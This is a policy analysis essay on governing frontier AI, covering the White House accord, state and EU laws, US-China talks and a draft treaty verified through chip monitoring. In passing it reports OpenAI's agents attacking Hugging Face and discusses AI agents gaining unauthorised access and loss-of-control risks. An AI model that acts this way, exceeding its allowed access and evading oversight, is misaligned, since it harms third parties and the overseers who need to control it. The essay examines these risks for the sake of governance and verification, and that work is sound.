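The American government first responded to the calls for outside checks with a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release. President Trump signed the order creating it on 2 June, 17 months after revoking President Biden's order on AI safety, PPC Land reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

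The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. It is two pages long, one of them for signatures. Trump signed it with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg of Meta, Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of control:

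- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports.

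The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows that the measures might eventually become law. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that it does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. No Chinese developer signed the accord, and it sets no limit on how fast anyone may advance.

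The accord does name some acts that outsiders can observe, such as hiring an external auditor. But hiring one doesn't show that the controls are good, because each company chooses both the controls and the auditor. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, so rivals won't see the findings unless the company or the auditor publishes them. OpenAI has said that its four assessors help it meet the accord. If so, a company can meet the accord with much less access than Altman had promised 17 days before Brockman signed it.

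On 3 December the government's AI task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which CNA lists. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" for the board committee to meet to review compliance. The deadlines make it easier to see which companies are late. But the companies are to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditors will presumably use. Those standards are also internal, so six auditors could approve six companies that do quite different things. It would help if the companies adopted one set of minimum standards at their regular meetings and let the auditors publish a pass or fail on each.

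### State laws and the European Union

California, New York and Illinois have made some safety promises legally binding. Amodei describes all three laws as transparency legislation, which requires developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, but it does not specify how safe their models must be. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Developers must report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

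New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the normal deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These laws let courts examine a company's published framework, which the White House accord does not. But a developer can usually change its framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by rewriting its policy. The fines are also very small compared with the possible gains. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a developer that stood to make $400 million would have to be fined for 400 violations before the fines matched its profit. For large companies, the laws probably work mainly through publicity, lawsuits and employees who speak up.

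The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Developers whose models pose systemic risks must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and order a developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

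For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. If the company expected a fine of that size on discovery, the expected penalty would exceed a gain of $400 million once the chance of discovery was above 27 per cent. But regulators seldom impose the maximum, and the chance of discovery depends on whether the Commission has enough experts.

The act was also not written to control the pace of development. It sets no waiting period, and its duties generally apply to models that a company puts on the European market. The use of AI that most worries advocates of pacing is a developer keeping its best model inside the company and using it to build the next one. A developer that does this may have few duties to the Commission, depending on how courts read the law.

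### Should federal law override the states?

Congress can pre-empt state law, either by replacing the states' rules with a national one or by forbidding states to make any. Developers and their allies in Congress, led by Senator Ted Cruz, say a single standard is better than dozens of different ones. Supporters of state laws answer that states have acted while Congress has not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state's law.

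The burden of differing state laws depends on whether they conflict. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, meets both New York's normal deadline and California's deadlines. Separate forms, definitions and audits for 50 states would be a real burden, but a federal law could remove most of it by setting a common format.

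The harder question is whether the federal rule should be a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. If Congress set a 15-day deadline as a ceiling, New York would lose its stricter 72-hour rule. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts overriding state rules only in return for a strict federal law, and would leave other matters such as child safety to the states.

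In October 2025 the policy writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged safety campaigners to accept a broad override of state AI laws in return for federal rules on frontier AI. They feared that concerns about jobs and children would soon drown out concerns about catastrophe, and that the industry's election spending would weaken the campaigners further. Shakeel Hashim, in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*, replied that such a deal could not pass, because each exception for an issue such as child safety would win Democratic votes but lose Republican ones. Pursuing it would also betray allies the campaigners would need again. He proposed trading federal safety rules for an override limited to the same subjects. The midterms have since strengthened his case, because Democrats won Congress and the industry's spending proved less frightening than Leicht had feared. A narrow trade would still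 need 60 votes in the Senate and a president willing to sign it.

### Three chief executives' plans

Hassabis, Altman and Amodei each published a plan for regulating frontier AI within five weeks in June and July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, finds that the plans have a lot in common. All three want independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also want a single body that sets standards, certifies companies and restricts access to models it considers too dangerous, with the United States in the lead. They would apply the rules only to the most powerful models.

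They disagree about how much power Washington should have, and Amodei would give it the most. In his own essay, also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he takes the Federal Aviation Administration as his model because it can ground unsafe aeroplanes. The government could block or reverse a release, but only because of risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research, and with protections against political favouritism. The testing could be done by a federal agency or by private evaluators that the government licenses and inspects. Anthropic would add fines that are tied to a company's worldwide revenue and rise with each repeated violation.

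An industry body could hold more of this authority. American stockbrokers pay for their own regulator, FINRA, which writes rules and can fine or expel them under the supervision of a federal agency. It has power because almost every broker who deals with the public has to belong to it. If AI developers could leave such a body whenever they liked, expulsion would not deter them. An industry regulator can hire experts faster and pay them better than a government agency can, but its largest members could write rules that disadvantage the smaller ones. The heads of three companies made that complaint when they stopped the plan for a self-regulator in August.

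Who can refuse approval matters most when a company disagrees with the evaluation. A private evaluator can refuse a certificate, but in practice only a court, an agency or customers who insist on certified models can give that refusal force. All three plans also began with tests before release, which come too late to control what a company does with a model in its own laboratory. By the end of November Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training as well, and wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". The Axios article on Ya Libnan noted that there had been no new laws and no real enforcement in the 11 weeks since his first essay. California's lawsuit is a partial exception, although there is no judgment yet.

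### How cryptographers handled a shared finding

That November, experts and rival companies showed how fast they can cooperate when they want to. Unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical attack on a family of encryption methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. The attack was far from practical, but banks, governments and software companies were already adopting these methods. According to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*, Anthropic privately told several cryptographers on 16 November. It also informed the US government.

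By 29 November, 21 cryptographers, including researchers from Stanford, MIT and IBM, had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group. They serve in a personal capacity and advise on how to disclose a weakness, warn the people it affects and prepare for the next one. The group published its first assessment on 30 November, the same day Anthropic published four papers. It agreed that the attack did not threaten systems in use, but expected researchers to improve it. The group and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to keep adopting the new methods and to make them easy to replace (MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*).

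The public therefore had an independent assessment two weeks after Anthropic first shared the finding, but had to wait more than six weeks for one after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The cryptographers had an easier job because they could check a mathematical argument on paper, while OpenAI's investigators needed the company's permission to see anything.

Of the four tests, the group did well on observation, independence and publication. It cannot penalise anyone, but it hardly needs to, since people who depend on encryption want to replace whatever is weak. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) reports that after Anthropic reported an attack in July on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, its designers withdrew it. The group's rules are less satisfactory. When it launched, its website did not explain how it would choose cases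 or publish its findings, or whether it had any formal authority, according to Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026).

The announcement also went badly. An Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, posted a link to the group's website early on a Sunday, before the group issued a statement. The post had 1.9 million views by midday, and people guessed that someone had broken the encryption that protects the internet. Weis then explained that the group was independent and he had not meant to hint at anything. Some experts blamed the lack of information for needless panic online and in boardrooms (The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026)). A one-page statement on the website that morning would have prevented much of the panic.

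A more sensitive case followed within days. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the older cryptography that does protect the internet. Both had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public, and that they would move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

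Secrecy was sensible here because a published method could have helped attackers before anyone had replaced the weak systems. But outsiders have to trust the two companies and the government about how serious the problem is and how promptly they reported it. Two members of Congress had already asked for a classified briefing on whether AI could break encryption, which is one way to get a report to people who need it without publishing it. In November, Chris Peikert, a member of the review group, had asked AI companies to let academic cryptographers use their best models and to report failed attacks as well as successful ones. Without reports of the failures, outsiders can't tell how many attempts a success took.

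A standing group of this kind could also review serious AI incidents, with its members and rules settled before the next one. Companies would give it less help, however. Anthropic gained prestige from its discovery and lost nothing by handing it over, but a developer has good reasons to withhold its records if its agents have attacked somebody or it has secretly broken a promise to slow down. The reviewers would need a legal right to see the records in those cases.

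## Agreements between governments

A court can order an American developer to hand over its records, but no court can make the US or Chinese government do so. States can usually withdraw from treaties, and if a state cheats, only other states can punish it, by retaliating, imposing sanctions or using force.

The stakes are also military, since a state that falls behind in AI may fear losing a war and not just customers, as a company would. Aditya Sinha, in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Someone who believes this has little reason to rely on a rival's promise, because if the rival cheated and gained a decisive advantage, nobody could punish it.

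Military secrecy makes cheating harder to detect. On 1 May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced that eight technology companies would run their AI on its classified networks, according to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026). Neither country is likely to let the other's inspectors near such systems.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

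American and Chinese leaders first discussed the dangers of AI in California in 2023, and their officials met in Switzerland the next year. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that, according to people who attended the Swiss talks, the Chinese delegates treated runaway AI as an academic question and soon turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, thought they saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. Even so, the two governments agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in more talks until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

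At a summit in Washington in late September, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" (SI) where China's State Council writes "AI". Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake, so American officials who say "SI" often mean AI in general, not systems far more capable than people. Negotiators would have to agree on what the term covers before they could limit anything.

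Trump also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, perhaps a year and a half (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). That is two or three times the lead that most measurements show. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down by as much as their lead without falling behind. If so, the United States could slow down more under Trump's figure than under the measured one, but Trump used his figure as a reason to keep going.

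By mid-November the incident channel was not yet working, and the governments still relied on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that AI needed "minimum guardrails". Trump said they had not discussed what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The next day Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported Xi as saying more generally that the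 two countries should keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Neither side could easily check a promise about military decisions, since a drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't.

### What an incident channel needs

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Triolo thinks one likely trigger for a notification is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a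 hospital.

If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company the way they attacked Hugging Face, Triolo's trigger would have required a warning, but Chan's might not have, because the attack did little damage. A low threshold produces earlier warnings, but each warning reveals something about a country's AI projects, so governments will be tempted to set the threshold high.

A government also cannot share information it doesn't have. OpenAI took days to notice the attack on Hugging Face, and developers covered by California's law report incidents to the state rather than to the federal officials who would use the channel.

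Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that neither government has a single institution with the ability to test models, authority over national security and access to the country's leaders. Technical experts could therefore agree on something that nobody at home had the power to carry out.

Advisers disagree about how ambitious the dialogue should be. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices that leaves out export controls and open models. The Center for American Progress wants the governments to discuss pacing as well (*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The think tank IFP suggests that the two governments write joint guidelines for periods of rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify an agreement. Work on verification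 is compatible with even the most modest agenda, because engineers can do it before either government has decided whether to slow down.

### Chinese reactions to calls for pacing

Chinese officials say they want cooperation on AI safety but object to arrangements that leave China behind. In mid-November, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI "a shared asset of humanity" and opposed "exclusive groupings" (Tseng 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). She was responding to a declaration in which the United States and nine partners promised to protect their AI supply chains. The state-run Global Times was much harsher about Amodei's September essay, calling the essay's plan an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

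Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai had already examined Anthropic's call in June for the option of a joint pause. They thought the call might have served the company's share sale, and noted that Anthropic released two advanced models five days after making it. They also gave three practical reasons why a pause would fail:

- A company could claim to have stopped while it continued training in a private data centre, and no independent body exists to check.
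- AI would advance by several generations while governments negotiated, so the agreement would be out of date when they signed it.
- Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers work on AI, and a pause could not reach them all.

American sceptics make similar points, and the analysis quotes several of them. The argument about start-ups is the weakest. Training a leading model probably costs more than a billion dollars, which hardly any start-up or university can afford. Small developers can still alter published models, but a pause on frontier training could achieve much of its aim even if they didn't take part. The problem of verification is harder to answer.

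None of this shows that Beijing would refuse a pause on equal terms. In 2024 its delegates dismissed the danger of runaway AI, but two years later Xi himself raised human control of AI with Trump. His remarks don't commit China to anything, but they make it easier for Chinese officials to discuss the subject.

### Four levels of agreement

Amodei's September essay sets out four levels of possible agreement with China, from easiest to hardest. The Indian Express describes what each level contains. The table's last column adds what one government could find out about the other's compliance.

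| Level | What both governments would do | What each could check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban AI assistance for biological weapons | Whether the other country's public models refuse to help |
| 2 | Require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release | Published results, and the models themselves after release |
| 3 | Set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement | Very little without access to training records |
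| 4 | Pause frontier development | Whether large data centres exist and use power, but not what they compute |

The first level needs the least trust, because neither government gains if terrorists can make a deadly virus. It would still burden China more, because most of its leading developers publish their models' weights and so can't enforce such a ban on users. It would also do little about a government's secret weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme for years after joining it.

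Bessent's proposed exchange of testing methods would be a step towards the second level, although sharing methods would not oblige anyone to use them. Both governments would also have to trust the test results, but a developer can make a model look safer by testing it badly. If a model's weights are published, the other government could repeat the tests.

At the third and fourth levels, each side gives up progress it could otherwise have made. Amodei considers a full pause unlikely because it would be so hard to verify.

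### Can the United States restrict chips and cooperate?

In his November essay, Amodei says the United States should seek coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He argues that a wider American lead over the next three to five years would create more room to negotiate limits. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient in frontier AI and considers it democracies' main advantage.

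US chip controls have not prevented talks with China. The Department of Commerce tightened them only days before the Shenzhen summit, but Xi still met Trump and the two agreed on minimum guardrails. Those guardrails required neither country to give anything up, so the summit does not show that China would accept a real limit while the controls remained. The Swiss talks of 2024 suggest that China would at least demand something in return.

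In the model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, a larger lead makes the leading country more willing to pause and the trailing country more inclined to race. By widening the US lead, export controls could therefore make the United States more willing to slow down and China less willing to join it. Sinha draws a similar conclusion from the model, and complains that Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident data with Beijing.

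A large American lead could also provoke the conflict it was meant to prevent. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that Beijing might think it had little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report warning that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or sabotage American projects before the advantage became permanent.

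A lead that takes three to five years to build would also come too late to help with the swarm of agents that Amodei fears within six to 12 months.

His position is still reasonable for the first two levels, where neither side has to give up its place in the race. It is much weaker for a speed limit, which would require China to slow down while it was behind and short of chips. The United States could improve the offer by announcing what would end the controls. For example, it could sell China a fixed number of chips for data centres that international inspectors monitor. China would get more computing power legally, and the United States would know where the chips were, which it doesn't when smugglers deliver them. But China might expel the inspectors and keep the chips.

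A government can also protect its lead by means other than chip controls. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a domestic slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from. That would reduce the disadvantage of slowing down first but not remove it, because Chinese developers also do their own research.

### From Bletchley to Paris

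Other governments have tried to reach agreement at a series of summits. At the first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. At the second, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to set limits on acceptable risk and not to develop any model they could not keep within those limits. The companies chose their own limits, and nobody could punish them for breaking the promise.

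The later summits paid less attention to catastrophe. France, which hosted the Paris summit in February 2025, emphasised investment and access to AI. China signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Anthropic criticised the meeting for a lack of urgency and wanted the next one to focus on AI's risks. But India, which hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, concentrated on AI's benefits for development.

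The risks returned to the agenda on 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron held a remote meeting with governments and seven companies. Libnanews (2026) lists Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the resulting declaration. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to make sure people can interrupt their models. Evaluations are to cover loss of control as well as misuse, and non-sensitive results will go into a public directory. Finland's president confirmed his country's support. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, offered technical cooperation but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways.

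Macron's office announced no timetable and no sanctions. Without a deadline, nobody can say a company is late building its interruption mechanism. The public directory is more promising, because outsiders could see which companies had contributed nothing to it.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to make AI central to the G20, a group of major economies, when Britain chairs it in 2027, and to draw on the expertise of the AI Security Institute. The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, and at Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Burnham is therefore more likely to win agreement on shared testing standards than on a limit on development.

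### A draft treaty against superintelligence

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is far more ambitious than anything these governments have discussed. A coalition led by the United States and China would stop the development of superintelligence until researchers could make it safe. People could keep using today's AI applications. Because the members would not trust each other, much of the draft concerns verification.

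The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and governments would monitor runs above 10^22 FLOP. The 10^24 limit is about a thousandth of the compute used to train today's leading models and roughly a twentieth of what GPT-4 probably used. A low limit leaves a wide margin of safety, but it would also stop many harmless projects.

The main objection is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds every year, then after six years 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 7 × 10^26 today, close to the present frontier. The draft therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. But a new training method can begin as a few lines on a whiteboard, and banning such work would require a large exception to the freedom of research.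 Inspectors could watch the few thousand people most able to do such research, though many would probably change jobs or countries to avoid being watched.

**Monitoring.** Owners would have to register any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and place it in a monitored facility. If each chip averages 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach the banned level, while a hidden cluster of 1,000 would take 29 days. Inspectors would therefore have to find even quite small data centres, though not every chip.

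A handful of factories make nearly all advanced chips and could record each sale, which would make the chips easier to trace. This concentration also makes export controls possible. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the American controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of regulating AI through its hardware. Chips that companies have already sold or smuggled are harder to trace, and China is building up its own production.

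Inspectors also have to know what registered chips are doing. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are working on. The chips' owner would give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of it to check that the snapshots matched. The sample of chips can be small. If 1 per cent of a country's registered chips are being used to break the rules, a random sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. This method would not detect chips that were never registered.

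States may refuse these checks because a snapshot contains the model's weights. Chatham House expects China to reject such inspections, and an American company would be unlikely to welcome them either. Inspectors could do the comparison on a sealed computer that outputs only whether the records match, but both governments would have to trust the computer.

Members of an agreement could enforce it with trade restrictions and, as a last resort, by sabotaging or destroying a data centre used to violate it, even in a country that had never signed. The United States and China could threaten most other countries this way, but not safely each other, because both have nuclear weapons.

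Mistakes would also be likely. Suppose 2 per cent of large data centres violate the treaty, and intelligence agencies correctly flag 90 per cent of those but also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the rest. If every flagged data centre were attacked, about 73 per cent of the targets would be complying with the treaty. An inspection before any attack would prevent most of these errors, if the suspected country allowed it.

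The draft's supporters can answer that even such dangers are small compared with extinction. The strength of this answer depends on one's prior belief about how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent may accept intrusive inspections and some risk of war, while someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent probably won't. A government also has to consider the medical and economic benefits that a long halt would postpone.

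### What one state can see of another

The history of nuclear arms control suggests that governments should start by limiting activities that each side can observe. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them from far away. It left out underground tests, which were easy to confuse with earthquakes. Verifying a ban on those would have required on-site inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many. The United States wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three.

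The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not end testing. Both countries moved their programmes underground and carried out most of their tests after signing it. An AI agreement that covered only released models could have a similar effect, since developers might keep their best models for internal use.

Parties can also undermine limits on countable items by making each item more capable. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, capped missile launchers, which satellites could photograph. It did not cap warheads, so both sides put several on each missile. A cap on chips would likewise encourage developers to get more out of every chip.

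Still, chips are much easier to count than progress. Large data centres are visible from space, and their power use gives a rough idea of their size. If each chip, with its share of the cooling, uses 1.5 kilowatts, a site that draws 150 megawatts can run about 100,000 of them. But nobody outside can tell what the chips are computing. According to Sinha, a data centre that trains its successor looks exactly like one "answering questions about recipes".

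Amodei cites SALT as a model for his speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Satellites could help check compliance with SALT, but they cannot measure a rate of improvement, which even people inside a company struggle to do. METR's estimate for Anthropic is too uncertain to show whether the company had complied with a treaty that allowed twice the old pace. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, adds that some critics attributed the growth to spending on computing power. A foreign government would have less access than METR and more reason to doubt the result.

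Negotiators could replace the rate with something easier to define, such as Amodei's waiting period, though someone would still have to examine records inside the other country's laboratories. They could also cap the computing power that each country devotes to AI research. According to Sinha, Amodei concedes that developers may find ways around limits on such inputs.

How often inspectors need to visit depends on how quickly a government that cheated could gain a decisive advantage. If that took 12 months of secret work, inspections every three months would leave the other side at least nine months to respond. If AI made research ten times as fast, the cheating government would need only about five weeks and could finish between two visits. Verification becomes harder as AI takes over more of the research, which is a reason to build the inspection system early.

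Arms control also shows that verification can improve after a first, limited agreement. As scientists learned to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit the size of underground tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibited all nuclear explosions and created a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories. The treaty has never entered into force, because the United States, China and several other countries have not ratified it, but the network has detected every North Korean test. The United States and China could begin just as modestly, with a trial inspection in each country of one data centre that does no secret work.
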